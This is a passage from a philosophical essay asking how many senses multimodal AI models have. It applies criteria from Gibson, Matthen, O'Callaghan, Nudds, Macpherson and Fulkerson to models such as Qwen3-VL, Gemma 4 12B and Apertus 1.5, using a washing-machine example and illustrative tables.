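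Discrete codes raise the opposite problem, because a gradual change from red to orange becomes a sudden switch between codes. Apertus 1.5 has 135,168 image and audio codes in total. Under the strictest version of the test, the model would have a separate sense for each code if ε were too small to connect any of their embeddings, and only one sense if ε were large enough to connect them all.

A better method would be to raise ε gradually and record how many connected groups remain. If the image codes joined into one group and the audio codes into another, and the two stayed separate over a wide range of values, this would be the nearest equivalent of two circles of quality. The codes' embeddings started out random, so any such grouping would have to come from training. Continuous patches have their smooth order from the start, but that is a weak reason to think only they could produce a single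 kind of experience. People can't distinguish endlessly fine shades either, and a model's later layers may treat similar codes alike.

The result could also depend on which layer is examined. Later layers often represent matching pictures and sounds in similar ways, so a series that is broken at the start of the backbone might be complete deeper in the network.

### Gaps in the numbers and gaps in experience

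Even a clear gap between picture states and sound states wouldn't establish a gap in experience. In *Low-Res Consciousness*, Yetter-Chappell uses the eye's blind spot to show why we can't read experience directly from physiology. The retina has no light-detecting cells where the optic nerve attaches. Someone who knew only this might expect a person with one eye closed to see a hole, but the brain fills it in, so the experience is continuous.

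Different stimuli can also produce the same experience. Helmholtz notes that red light mixed with green-blue light looks the same white as yellow light mixed with ultramarine. Conversely, the same radiation looks like light to the eye and feels like heat to the skin. Those experiences differ so much that physicists once thought they had different causes.

For models, distance has a further problem, because it can depend on how the network happens to store its numbers. Suppose a step in a network multiplies a state h by a matrix W. If the step before it is also linear, an engineer can change that step so that it produces Ah, where A is any invertible matrix, and replace W with WA⁻¹. The result stays the same:

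(WA⁻¹)(Ah) = Wh

A transformation of a multimodal model's internal states can move its picture states and sound states closer together or further apart without changing anything the model does afterwards. It would be odd if this gave the model a new kind of experience or removed one. We could avoid the problem by measuring distance only by which inputs the model can tell apart, but that would test discrimination, and a simple sensor can discriminate without experiencing anything.

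### A model's own reports

Yetter-Chappell trusts evidence about experience more when reports and physiology agree. If one-eyed aliens with a blind spot like ours said that they see a hole exactly where their optic nerve attaches, the simplest explanation would be that their experience really has a hole. Similar agreement would be valuable for models, but their reports are poor evidence because their training text is full of human descriptions of the senses. A model could say that seeing blue is completely different from hearing a high note, whether or not it experiences either. A text-only model can give the same answer even though it has never received a picture or a sound.

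## Testing by exploration, capacity and everyday purpose

Some philosophers and psychologists tell the senses apart by what a perceiver does or by what it can find out. Applying their tests to a model doesn't require deciding first whether it is conscious. How a model gathers information is also easier to observe than what its inputs feel like, if they feel like anything.

### Looking and listening as activities

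In *The Senses Considered as Perceptual Systems* (1966), the psychologist James Gibson described the senses as ways of paying attention: looking, listening, touching, smelling and tasting. He started from the fact that the signals from our sense organs keep changing while the things we perceive stay the same. When someone turns a cup in her hands, the pressure on her fingers and the image in her eyes change, yet she perceives one cup with a constant shape. Gibson thought her movements help her do this by revealing which features stay constant.

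In the unpublished manuscript *Note on The Differences between a Sensory Modality and a Perceptual System*, Gibson (1972) distinguished two things that people call a sense. One is a channel that carries signals from receptors to the brain. The other is a perceptual system, a loop in which the perceiver also adjusts the organ and so changes what it receives next. For Gibson, a sense includes the muscles that aim the eyes or guide the hands.

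A model that receives only the washing-machine photo has no such loop. Its attention layers give some parts of the photo more weight than others, but Gibson distinguished filtering inside the nervous system from outward movements of the eyes, head or hands. Filtering can't reveal the back of the machine. Gibson's view therefore implies that the model isn't looking, but it leaves open whether the model perceives anything, because he also recognised "imposed" perception, which happens when something stimulates a passive organ.

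Matthen uses activities to count senses. Two activities certify each other for a property if a perceiver can use each to check what they learned about that property from the other. Looking at a door and feeling it certify each other for shape, but not for colour or weight. Activities belong to one sense only if they certify each other for every property that either detects. Looking at the door from the side and looking at it in better light meet this condition, so both belong to sight.

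By this rule flavour belongs to a single sense because chewing and savouring test all of it together, even though it depends on receptors in the tongue and nose and on a nerve in the face. The same rule could merge a model's inputs. Suppose a model can explore a video only by replaying part of it, with picture and sound together. One replay can then confirm what another revealed about both colour and pitch, so the model would have one sense, even with separate encoders for pictures and sound. If engineers replaced the joint replay with separate controls for the picture and the soundtrack, the model would have two senses.

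Matthen's rule doesn't count momentary passive touch as a sense, because someone who bumps into a sharp edge feels contact on her skin without exploring anything. Most people would still say she felt the edge by touch. Matthen accepts this exclusion but keeps a second classification for scientific purposes, which groups receptors by the kind of energy they respond to. A system with a built-in camera that it can't aim would have a sense under the scientific classification but not under the exploratory one.

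### Zooming in on a picture

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) describes versions of Qwen3-VL that can zoom in on a picture while working on an answer. The model writes the coordinates of a rectangle, a tool crops and enlarges that part of the picture, and the result enters the backbone as new input. This is the kind of loop Gibson described, since the model's own action determines what it receives next.

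Choosing where to look turned out to be the hard part. On V*, a test that asks about details in high-resolution pictures, the 8-billion-parameter model answered 87.96 percent of questions correctly. About 74 percent of its mistakes came from zooming in on the wrong region, not from misinterpreting the right one. The model was also less certain about coordinates than about the rest of what it wrote. The researchers measured this as entropy:

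H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability the model assigns to the j-th entry in its vocabulary being the next token, so H is high when the probability is spread across many entries. H averaged 0.522 for the coordinates, 0.229 for the reasoning and 0.006 for the answer.

To improve how the model chose regions, the researchers restarted it from the point just before it made that choice, so that it tried several regions for the same question. A second model judged whether each enlarged region contained enough evidence for the answer. The researchers used these judgements to adjust only the tokens in which the model chose the region, and trained the rest of the response on the final result. Accuracy rose by 4.7, 4.1 and 4.3 percentage points on three tests, and by 10.0, 12.4 and 15.8 points for a smaller model with 2 billion parameters. Gibson held that perceptual systems, unlike channels,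 can improve with practice, and this training is a fairly literal example.

But a model that asks for a closer view isn't always looking. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) reports an audit of six models on five sets of tests. The researchers intervened to find out whether the views a model requested affected its answers. In many cases they didn't. In others the model used what it received but planned its requests badly, and a well-calibrated minority accounted for most of the overall gain in accuracy. Gibson remarked that a man can appear to be looking while he is thinking of something else. We need evidence that the new view affected what a model did next before we credit it with looking.

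Even when a model zooms in on an image, it is exploring a picture and not the scene. Gibson called looking at pictures perception at second hand, because someone else chose the viewpoint. Like a person examining a photograph with a magnifying glass, the model can find small print on a washing machine's label but can't look behind the machine.

### Turning a robot's head

A robot can explore its surroundings by moving its camera. *SaPaVe* (2026) describes a model that receives an instruction, the current camera image and sometimes depth information, and predicts the robot's next several movements. At each step, two of the numbers it produces set how far the head carrying the camera tilts and turns. The researchers trained the model first to aim the camera, then to combine this with manipulation. They report that it excels at complex tasks that require both.

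Another system, *ActiveScale* (2026), predicts the positions of the camera and both grippers as a single action. If a sense needs its own controls, SaPaVe has a better claim to one than ActiveScale. But people still count as looking when they move their eyes and hands together to pick up a cup.

Movement alone isn't exploration. Gibson distinguished exploratory activity, such as peering round a corner, from performatory activity, such as picking something up. *ActiveArena* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, makes nearly the same distinction between actions that acquire information and actions that advance the task. A robot might open a washing machine's door to put clothes in or to see whether a coin is stuck in the drum. The movement could be identical in both cases, so to tell them apart we would have to find out how the robot uses what it then sees.

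In *Generalist Open-World Temporal Perception*, Sminchisescu (2026) holds that a system already perceives when it infers what is in the world from inputs it didn't choose, and that choosing its inputs makes it an agent as well. He points out that even a passive viewer can learn a lot about the world from a video, because it contains the consequences of actions. Gibson partly agrees, since he thought a film contains much more information than a still picture.

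*S1-VL* (2026) mentions a method called Zooming without Zooming, which aims to give a model the benefits of close inspection during training so that it needn't zoom when it answers. If the method worked perfectly, a model trained this way would answer questions about a photo as well as a slower model that zooms, but only the slower model would count as having a sense under an exploration test. This is a serious objection to using exploration to decide whether a model has a sense at all. Exploration seems better suited to describing how well a model can use one.

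### Exploring sound and text

A model with suitable tools could explore a recording much as it explores an image by zooming. It could replay two seconds of the rattle, slow it down or filter out the low hum of the motor. Each of these operations can be used to check what the others reveal about pitch and rhythm, but none can confirm the machine's colour, so by Matthen's rule they belong to a different sense from zooming. A robot with microphones could also turn its head or move closer, as people do to locate a sound.

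By this rule, text could be a separate sense for a model that searches documents, at least if a document counts as part of the model's environment. The model can search a repair manual, open a chapter and go back to check a sentence, and each of these activities can confirm what another found about which words the manual contains. They belong to a different sense from zooming in on a scanned page, which also reveals the colour of the ink. Matthen's full definition would still exclude text because it involves no receptors.

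A model with no tools can still ask the owner to photograph the hose from behind. This changes what the model receives next, but the owner decides whether to help and where to point the camera. Matthen stresses that people using the device that turns a camera's picture into touch must control the camera themselves. Asking someone else to do it is a much weaker form of control.

The result of Matthen's rule also depends on how broadly we describe an activity. A glance at the whole washing-machine photo can't confirm the part number that zooming in reveals, so on a strict reading glancing and zooming would be two senses. A person who looks across a room and then walks over to read a label would also be using two senses. We could avoid this by calling both activities "looking", but we would need a reason to group them that doesn't already assume they belong to sight.

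### Senses as capacities

In *Senses as Capacities*, O'Callaghan (2021) similarly thinks that exploratory activities are too varied to separate the senses by themselves. He starts instead from perceptual capacities, which are abilities to detect something and tell it apart from other things in a way that can affect the perceiver's thoughts and actions. Capacities persist when nobody is using them, so a model that can see still has sight when a user sends only text.

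O'Callaghan holds that a sense is a bundle of capacities that share a way of gathering information. Capacities share a way when they serve to extract the same kind of information from the same medium. Sight extracts information from light, and hearing from pressure waves. This account is meant to explain how we can perceive one property in different ways, as when we see or feel a shape, and different properties in the same way, as when we see shape and colour. The physics of each medium helps explain why certain capacities go together. Light has wavelengths far smaller than everyday objects, so it carries fine detail about their edges. The sound waves we hear are centimetres to many metres long, so they carry very little of this detail.

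Bundles can overlap, since sight and hearing both include the capacity to detect movement. Some capacities, such as perceiving flavour, need several senses at once. A model might match the rhythm of a knock to the wobble of the drum in a video, which it couldn't do from the picture or the soundtrack alone. On O'Callaghan's view this would be a joint use of two senses, so a backbone that combines its inputs is not evidence that the model has only one sense. Sminchisescu adds that converting inputs to tokens doesn't make them interchangeable as evidence, because they still differ in resolution, uncertainty and how they relate to the world.

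A robot with a camera and microphones therefore has sight and hearing if it can use them to detect and distinguish things. O'Callaghan doesn't require a sense organ to be made of cells or to have evolved. He even thinks it plausible that practised users of the camera-and-skin device have a form of sight that makes use of touch. His account is less clear about a model that receives files, because his media are physical kinds such as light and pressure waves, while bytes can carry any information. It therefore also faces the problem of where to draw the model boundary, which is the main objection to applying it here.

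Text has no medium of this kind wherever we draw the boundary. The neuroscientist David Eagleman has proposed that people might gain a "Twitter sense" if engineers connected them to the right data feed. O'Callaghan would be surprised if this produced a genuine sense, because the new information would have to become part of a person's existing perceptual abilities. A multimodal model already integrates typed text well with its other inputs, so this doubt applies less to such a model.

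The account is more helpful with duplicate routes. O'Callaghan supposes that Grice's creature with two pairs of eyes can aim each pair separately and doesn't fuse what the pairs detect, whereas we do fuse the images from our two eyes. The creature then has two particular senses, both of them sight. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni receives each picture by two routes, but neither can be aimed at something else. If the backbone combines what the routes carry, the model has one sense of sight with two inputs.

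### Capacities compared with systems

Philosophers also disagree about whether a sense is a capacity or the system that provides it. In *Multimodal Perception and the Distinction Between the Senses*, Richardson argues that on either view, interaction between the senses rules out some ways of distinguishing them but doesn't make the distinction impossible or pointless.

For models, the choice between defining senses as capacities and defining them as systems matters most when different machinery does the same job. Gemma 4 12B, which has no picture encoder, reads posters about as well as its larger relative, which has one. If senses are capacities, this difference in design is no reason to say the two models have different senses. If senses are systems, one model has a part for pictures that the other lacks, and we have to decide whether that part matters. Similarly, when Ge and colleagues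 removed the experts that mostly received pictures, the models kept nearly all of the capacities tested.

Anyone who holds a capacity view must also decide how finely to divide capacities. Qwen3.8 could compare the legs of two ants but did little better than chance at comparing their jaws. For O'Callaghan, detecting different features involves different capacities, so the model may lack one. Hornett (2021) instead proposes only a few broad perceptual capacities, each closely tied to a sense. A perceiver can have each of them to a greater or lesser degree in many respects. The model would then have one capacity for sight that works badly on ants' jaws. This seems closer to how people talk about someone with poor eyesight, and it prevents a long list of failures from becoming a dispute about how many senses a model has.

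### Why anyone asks which sense it was

Nudds thinks an account of the senses should explain why it is worth distinguishing them. Suppose Alice perceived a vase. If we learn that she saw it, we can expect her to know its colour, shape and position. If we learn that she touched it, we can expect her to know other things, such as its texture. Knowing which sense she used helps us predict what she believes and will do.

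Nudds concludes that senses are ways of perceiving things, and that we group these ways by a convention that has to be useful. We don't count the left eye and the right eye as two senses, because it rarely matters which one someone used. We also don't distinguish senses by differences that other people can't easily detect, such as which brain processes were involved. This explains why people mention eyes and hands when asked what makes an experience seeing or touching, even though the organs don't define the senses on this view.

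The same reasoning applies to the washing machine. Suppose a repair firm's model has received one message about the machine, and an employee wants to know what she can ask the model. The message might be a photo of the front, a recording, or the typed sentence "My white front-loader is eleven years old and knocks when it spins." The table lists the information she could reasonably expect the model to have in each case.

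| Question | It saw the photo | It heard the recording | It read the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the detergent drawer open? | Yes | No | No |
| Does the knocking speed up? | No | Yes | No |
| What colour is the machine? | Yes | No | Yes |
| How old is it? | At best a guess | No | Yes |

If a colleague tells her only that the model "knows about the machine", she can't predict any of this. If he says it saw the machine, she can ask about the drawer. If he says it read about it, she should ask the owner for a photo first, because any answer about the drawer would be a guess. The distinction helps her whether the model uses an encoder, a linear projection or discrete codes.

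Words borrowed from human perception can also mislead users. Someone who hears a recording can usually tell whether it is loud, but Apertus 1.5 can't. Saying that a model "saw" or "heard" something is useful only to the extent that its abilities resemble ours or users know where they differ.

The labels also have to be easy to apply. A user knows whether she attached a photo, but she may not know that a separate tool turned it into a caption and gave the backbone only the caption. She would then say that the model saw the photo and expect it to have information about the drawer. By Nudds's standard, the difference between receiving a photo and receiving a caption is worth marking, and developers could make it easier to detect by telling users when a tool has replaced a picture with words.

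None of this makes reading a sense. Nudds is concerned with different ways of perceiving the same object, and someone who reads about a washing machine perceives the words, not the machine. Under the existing convention, people don't count reading as a separate sense. They might find it useful to do so for models, since a typed message and a screenshot of it let a model answer different questions. For example, only the screenshot shows that the owner underlined "eleven".

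Matthen objects to the view that convention settles what counts as a sense. He thinks that we begin with a general concept of a sense, which science can refine, and that each supposed sense either fits it or doesn't. Pain, for example, turned out to be more varied than people had assumed. Some pains depend on their own receptors, while others are just very intense sounds or lights. If senses were only a matter of agreement, it would be hard to explain how we could discover this.

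Nudds's view also poses a problem for anyone who wants to count a model's senses. He says that if people gained a new ability, such as detecting magnetic fields, there would be no answer to whether it was a new sense, because no convention covers the case. Models are at least as unfamiliar, so on his view the employee can be right about what she can learn from the model even though there is no fact about how many senses it has.

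## Combining the results into a count, with three worked cases

Bat echolocation shows how the criteria can give conflicting results for a real animal. The organ and the stimulus suggest hearing, while the content suggests sight. Nobody knows what echolocation is like for the bat, or whether it is like anything. Macpherson describes echolocation as partly like human sight, partly like human hearing and partly unlike either.

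Two criteria favor hearing and one counts against it, but the two aren't independent. Macpherson points out that responding to a particular stimulus is itself a property of the organ. So anyone who counts both criteria may be counting the ears' sensitivity to sound twice.

The answer also affects how many senses the bat has. The bat uses the same ears to hear other things, such as the calls of other bats, so its ears serve two senses if echolocation is a form of sight and only one if it is hearing.

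### Ranking the criteria

One policy is to choose a single criterion and accept whatever result it gives. According to Gray, Grice came close to suggesting a more flexible policy of examining which criteria apply in a difficult case and how much weight each deserves.

Giving one criterion priority is risky, as Keeley's definition shows. It starts from the class of physical energy, and a pit viper's eyes and pits both detect electromagnetic radiation. Gray argues that Keeley must therefore count them as one kind of sense, although the biologists whose practice Keeley wanted to follow count two.

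Gray would use the criteria to explain why an animal came to have a separate sense. The snake's pits belong to a largely separate anatomical system, evolved much later than its eyes, and still work when there is little to see. They also detect radiation that warm bodies emit, while eyes mostly detect sunlight that objects reflect. Together these facts explain what the snake gains from the pits, and no single fact has to determine whether the pits are a separate sense.

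A model's development can take the place of evolution in such an explanation. The language model in Qwen3-VL existed before its developers joined a picture encoder to it, so there is reason to treat pictures as a separate addition. There is less reason to separate pictures from sound in Apertus 1.5, because its backbone learned both kinds of code in the same stage of training. Gray admits that evolutionary explanations don't resolve every case either, and he is unsure whether smell and taste are two senses in humans.

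### Placing the senses in a space

Macpherson sees no need to rank the criteria, because people care about all of them. Nudds says we distinguish the senses because doing so tells us about what another person knows. Macpherson replies with the example of someone who says she is seeing a pot of green tea. She may want to tell others that she can detect its colour, but she may also be asking them to leave the lights on, describing her experience or reminding them that she needs her eyes.

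On Macpherson's view, senses differ by degree. She would plot each sense by its properties in a space with many dimensions, where similar senses lie close together. She expects human sight to lie nearer to bee sight than to bat echolocation, and suspects that the five familiar senses would form clusters.

In Macpherson's first sketch of this idea, the four criteria seemed to be the dimensions. Gray objected that the order of the senses would then be arbitrary, because light, pressure waves and airborne chemicals have no natural order, and that the distances between them would mean nothing. Macpherson accepts the point and now uses each criterion to generate a set of measurable dimensions. For organs, these could include mass, number of neurons and width of field. Human sight, for example, covers just under 180 degrees from side to side, while hearing covers all 360.

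Stimuli are harder to plot. Smell has no place on a scale of light wavelengths, and putting it at zero would wrongly imply that it responds to light of zero wavelength. Smell could score zero if each wavelength had its own dimension measuring sensitivity to it, but the space would then not show that 550 nanometres is closer to 551 than to 700. Macpherson therefore uses wavelength as one dimension and sensitivity as another.

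This keeps the wavelengths in order, but it makes each sense a curve instead of a point. The distance between two curves would have to be defined, and the statistical method she recommends for analysing the space works on points. One could turn each curve into a list of sensitivities at chosen wavelengths, but this brings back the separate dimensions she wanted to avoid. The difficulty seems technical rather than fatal, since senses with overlapping ranges would still be classed as similar.

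Scale is a more serious source of arbitrariness. Stretching one dimension moves senses apart along it and can change which of them are nearest neighbours. Macpherson suggests either dividing each dimension by its standard deviation, so that all of them have the same spread, or giving more weight to dimensions we already think important. With the second remedy, the space may only reflect the opinions we put into it.

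She hopes principal component analysis will reveal something new. This method replaces the original dimensions with uncorrelated ones, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. If x is a sense's list of scores, the first new dimension is the direction w, of length 1, for which the values w·x vary most across the senses. In one of her examples, researchers described 60 tumours by the activity of 1,416 genes and found that five new dimensions explained most of the differences. They could interpret these as characteristics of tumours they hadn't considered before.

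The method can't give a model's count directly, because someone must first decide which items to plot. Macpherson proposes running the analysis with touch as one sense and again with touch as three, to see which gives the more useful result. She acknowledges that scientists often adjust the items, dimensions and scales until the result is informative. That is reasonable when the new dimensions match something that can be checked independently, as with the tumours, but less reassuring when the only check is whether the count seems right.

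A single model also provides too few items. Any three points lie in a plane, so text, pictures and sound fit in two dimensions for any model. An informative analysis would have to include the inputs of many models, and preferably animal senses too.

### Letting the purpose decide

Fulkerson (2014), in *Rethinking the senses and their interactions*, defends a third policy, which he calls sensory pluralism. On this view, there are several correct ways to divide the senses, and which one to use depends partly on what we want to explain.

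Fulkerson's main example is the receptors in human skin that respond to warmth and cold. When someone tests bath water with her hand, she feels it through these receptors and pressure receptors working together, so the temperature receptors belong to touch. They also signal damaging heat and cold, and many of their nerve fibres resemble those for pain and take a similar route through the spinal cord, so they belong to the pain system. And they help keep the body at the right temperature, so they belong with the systems behind hunger and thirst. Fulkerson thinks all three classifications are true, so a dispute about where the receptors really belong wrongly assumes that there is only one answer.

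Pluralism still rules out some classifications. Fulkerson compares the senses to a Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see as a cube facing either of two ways but never as a sphere. For pluralism to apply, a system must have parts with different functions, some parts must serve more than one larger system, and the facts must limit how we can group them. A can opener doesn't meet these conditions because its cutting wheel has only one job.

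Models meet these conditions to different degrees. The picture encoder in Qwen3-VL is rather like the cutting wheel, since it only processes pictures and video. The backbone has far more overlap, because the same layers process the washing-machine photo, the owner's question and the model's answer. Pluralism is therefore more informative about the backbone than about the encoder.

Under this policy, every count needs a purpose. An engineer who wants to know which inputs will fail if one parameter file is corrupted should count the parts dedicated to each input. An employee at the repair firm who wants to know what she can ask the model should count the ranges of properties it can detect. No sensible purpose calls for counting each of the 3,840 numbers in a Gemma 4 12B embedding as a sense.

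Fulkerson expects many disputes about the senses to turn out to be verbal once people state their purposes. The dispute over whether a model has one channel or several is only partly verbal. Whether the model processes pictures and sound separately in its early layers is a factual question, and the results of experiments on it don't depend on anyone's purposes.

### Three models, criterion by criterion

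The table applies the four criteria to Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 12B and Apertus 1.5, with the model boundary drawn in three places. It leaves out text, and the organ rows use the narrow form of the organ criterion.

| Criterion | Model boundary | Qwen3-VL (separate encoder) | Gemma 4 12B (encoder-free) | Apertus 1.5 (discrete codes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximal stimulus | Devices | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Proximal stimulus | Files | 1 | 1 | 1 |
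| Proximal stimulus | Backbone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dedicated organ | Devices | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Dedicated organ | Files | 1 | 2, or 0 if a projection is too simple | 2 |
| Dedicated organ | Backbone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Representational content, early layers | Any | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Representational content, later layers | Any | 1, shared with text | 1, shared with text | 1, shared with text |
| Phenomenal character | Any | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

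The entries for later layers are based on experiments with other models and on the assumption that these three models also represent a thing in similar ways whether they receive it as a picture, a sound or a word.

Qwen3-VL never scores above 1, because it doesn't take sound. It has several senses only if text counts as one. The model's separate encoder makes it the clearest example of a dedicated organ, but it is the least useful of the three cases for deciding whether pictures and sound belong to one sense or two.

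For Gemma 4 12B and Apertus 1.5, the choice of boundary affects the counts more than the difference between the designs does. Moving the boundary from the devices to the files reduces the stimulus count from 2 to 1 for both models. Replacing continuous patches with discrete codes changes the table only if one thinks a linear projection is too simple to be an organ.

The zeros follow from where the boundary lies, so they are not a discovery that the model lacks senses.

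At the file boundary, both of these models have one sense by the stimulus criterion and two by the organ criterion. The pit viper is a precedent for following the organ criterion and counting two, but an imperfect one, because the snake's eyes and pits detect different wavelengths, while the bytes of a photo and a recording don't differ physically.

Someone who ranks the criteria must choose a row and defend it. The row for content in the early layers has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the boundary, and it gives a count of 2 for both models that accept sound. A pluralist can use different rows for different purposes, as long as she states the purpose each time.

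At the file boundary, including text would raise only the organ count, and only if the embedding table counts as an organ.

### A small space for text, pictures and sound

The made-up scores below illustrate what Macpherson's policy would involve for a model. They rate an imaginary model on four dimensions, each from 0 to 1. The first dimension comes from the stimulus criterion, the second from the organ criterion, and the last two from the content criterion. The example omits phenomenal character because there would be no basis for scoring it.

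| Dimension | Text | Pictures | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on a physical stimulus | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Dedicated processing before the backbone | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detail about layout in space | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Detail about timing | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The distance between two inputs a and b is:

d(a, b) = √(Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − bₖ)²)

Here aₖ and bₖ are their scores on dimension k, and wₖ is the weight of that dimension. With all weights equal to 1, the squared distance between pictures and sound is 0.04 + 0 + 0.49 + 0.81 = 1.34, so the distance is about 1.16. The next table gives the distance for each pair with different weights.

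| Weights | Text and pictures | Text and sound | Pictures and sound | Closest pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.16 | Pictures and sound |
| Physical stimulus raised to 3 | 1.65 | 1.95 | 1.19 | Pictures and sound |
| Layout in space raised to 3 | 1.65 | 1.35 | 1.52 | Text and sound |
| Timing raised to 3 | 1.21 | 1.76 | 1.72 | Text and pictures |
| Dedicated processing left out | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.16 | Text and pictures |

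Any two of pictures, sound and text can count as the most similar pair, depending on which criterion matters most. Someone who thinks a sense is mainly a way of responding to physical stimuli will group pictures with sound and leave text apart. Someone who cares mostly about spatial layout will group sound with text, because neither conveys much of it.

Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation doesn't remove the problem. It groups pictures with sound when all four dimensions are used, but groups pictures with text when dedicated processing is left out. Leaving out a dimension is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so choosing the dimensions is part of choosing the weights.

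Even with agreed weights, a count requires a rule for how close two inputs must be to belong to one sense. With equal weights, a limit of 1.1 gives three senses, 1.18 gives two by grouping pictures with sound, and 1.4 gives one. One could try to set the limit by adding human sight and hearing to the space and requiring them to count as two senses. But people disagree about how many senses humans have, so this would help only with the least disputed ones. O'Callaghan notes that taste and smell might be a single chemical sense and that touch might split into separate senses for heat and pressure.

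Macpherson could accept all of this, since she doesn't think senses fall into a few separate kinds. Her space is better suited to describing how a model's inputs resemble each other and their nearest equivalents in animals than to counting the model's senses.

### Touch, one sense with many receptors

Touch is the best human precedent for the view that a model with several input parts has only one sense. The skin has different receptors for pressure, vibration, warmth and cold, and other receptors in the muscles and joints detect how the hand is moving. Most people still count touch as one sense. Fulkerson (2011), in *The unity of haptic touch*, defends this view against researchers who divide touch into a skin sense and a movement sense.

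He first argues that the usual reasons for dividing touch into several senses also apply to sight. One reason is that a person can lose one part of touch and keep another, but people can also lose the ability to see motion and still see colour. Another is that touch combines information from separate channels, but so does sight, which uses two eyes and different brain systems for colour, shape and motion.

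On his view, touch is unified because it assigns all the properties it detects to the same objects. Researchers call this binding. When someone picks up a small metal ball, she feels one thing that is round, smooth, cool and heavy. If it warms up, she feels a change in that same thing. Sight similarly assigns a colour, a shape and a motion to one object.

Fulkerson contrasts binding with association, which links separate experiences. Suppose someone sees a red ball and hears it sound a note. She hears a pitch and a loudness that belong to the note, and sees a colour and a shape that belong to the ball. Linking the note to the ball is a further step that isn't possible with either sense alone. Association can also change what people perceive. When two dots cross on a screen, people are more likely to see them bounce off each other if a click sounds as they meet.

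Someone who both sees and holds a ball seems to assign colour and coolness to the same object, which on this account would make sight and touch one sense. Fulkerson replies that sight and touch represent even a property they share in different ways. For example, people detect shape more slowly by touch, and they can see it from shading. But heat and pressure receptors also work in measurably different ways, and he doesn't divide touch for that reason. He still needs to explain why such differences separate sight from touch but not one part of touch from another.

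Ratcliffe, in *What Is Touch?*, agrees that touch shouldn't be divided but denies that anything unites it. Touch doesn't always require physical contact with the object, which is the obvious candidate for a unifying feature. People can feel the heat of a fire across a room, someone exploring the ground with a cane feels the ground as well as the cane, and a hand on the back is usually felt through a shirt. Ratcliffe concludes that touch is too varied for any criterion to include all of it and exclude the other senses.

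Ratcliffe treats touch as a single sense because its parts depend on each other. Feeling that a surface is wet, for example, often requires feeling both pressure and cold. He distinguishes this from cases where one sense only changes what another perceives, as when the look of food affects its taste. He allows that the stronger dependence may sometimes occur between separate senses, but he thinks it occurs throughout touch.

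Macpherson considers it an open question whether touch is one sense. The skin has distinct receptors for pressure, temperature and pain, but some neurons respond to two or all three. These neurons might show that touch is a single sense, or only that several senses interact.

The precedent therefore helps the single-channel view in one respect, because separate encoders or projections for pictures and sound don't prove that a model has two senses, just as separate receptors don't prove that touch is several senses. The precedent also shows that people can treat something as one sense without being able to say what unites it.

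Touch combines its signals unusually early, starting in the skin, where some pressure receptors also respond to cooling. In Gemma 4 12B, pictures and sound remain largely separate for about the first 12 layers of the backbone, which makes them more like sight and hearing than like pressure and cold.

### What the count changes

Suppose a model receives a video of the washing machine, with sound, and answers that the knocking comes from the drum. If the model has separate senses for pictures and sound, it has integrated information from two senses. If it has only one, it has bound a sound to an object much as human sight binds a colour to a shape. The answer and its usefulness to the owner are the same either way.

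The two descriptions also fit the model's mistakes. In the tests by Piao and colleagues, when a recording conflicted with a photo and a typed sentence, Gemma 4 E4B's answer almost never matched the recording. One could say that the model relies more on sight than on hearing, or that it has a single sense that gives little weight to some cues, and the percentages don't support one description over the other.

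Scientists have a precise model of how people combine cues about the same property, and it doesn't settle the count either. Mandrigin, in *Multisensory Integration and Sense Modalism*, explains it with someone who measures a cup twice and gets 4 and 5 centimetres. With equal trust in both measurements, she would average them and get 4.5. If she took more care the first time, she might give that measurement a weight of 0.75 and the other 0.25:

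0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 5 = 4.25

According to this model, when someone both sees a cup and feels its height, the brain weights each cue by its reliability. But Mandrigin notes that overlapping cues occur within a single sense as well as across senses. So a multimodal model could weight the knocks it detects in a soundtrack against the movements it detects in the video whether it had one sense or two. Mandrigin also argues that evidence that people combine cues this way doesn't show that any of their experiences belongs to two senses at once.

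Smooth blending also doesn't show that there is only one sense. *Explaining Multisensory Experience* gives the example of eating, where aroma, taste, texture and temperature seem to merge into a new whole. Someone who eats a favourite meal with a bad cold discovers how much of the flavour depended on smell. If taste and smell are two senses, they combine so well that people rarely notice both are involved.

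Disabling one input to a model can show that two functions use different parts, but not that they belong to different senses. Suppose disabling a model's sound projection left its understanding of pictures intact. If that were enough to count two senses, human sight would also have to be split into a sense of colour and a sense of motion, because a brain lesion can impair either one without the other.

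One practical question may seem to depend on the count but doesn't. The owner might trust the model's diagnosis more if both the photo and the recording supported it, on the assumption that two senses are better than one. What matters is whether the errors are independent. For two equally reliable estimates, each with error variance σ², the error variance of their average is:

σ²(1 + ρ)/2

Here ρ is the correlation between the two estimates' errors. If the errors are uncorrelated, ρ is 0 and averaging halves the variance. If they are perfectly correlated, ρ is 1 and the second estimate adds nothing. An engineer could measure ρ without deciding how many senses the model has. Two photos from different angles might have less correlated errors than a photo and a noisy recording.

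### The risk of circularity in using Matthen's definition

Matthen's requirement that the senses jointly influence beliefs, actions and learning might seem to let us infer the number of senses from how they combine. In the washing-machine case, the picture and the recording both influence the model's answer, so one might conclude that the model has two senses.

This argument assumes what it needs to prove, since saying that two faculties jointly influence the answer presupposes that there are two. A defender of the single channel will describe the same process as one faculty using two kinds of data, as sight uses colour and shape. The joint influence is real under both descriptions, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

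One can use the definition without circularity by keeping it separate from the test that divides the senses, as Matthen does. One first divides a model's faculties by their activities, organs or contents, and then asks whether each faculty belongs to a group that influences the model's conclusions. The definition helps to decide which faculties are senses, but their number depends on the test used to divide them.
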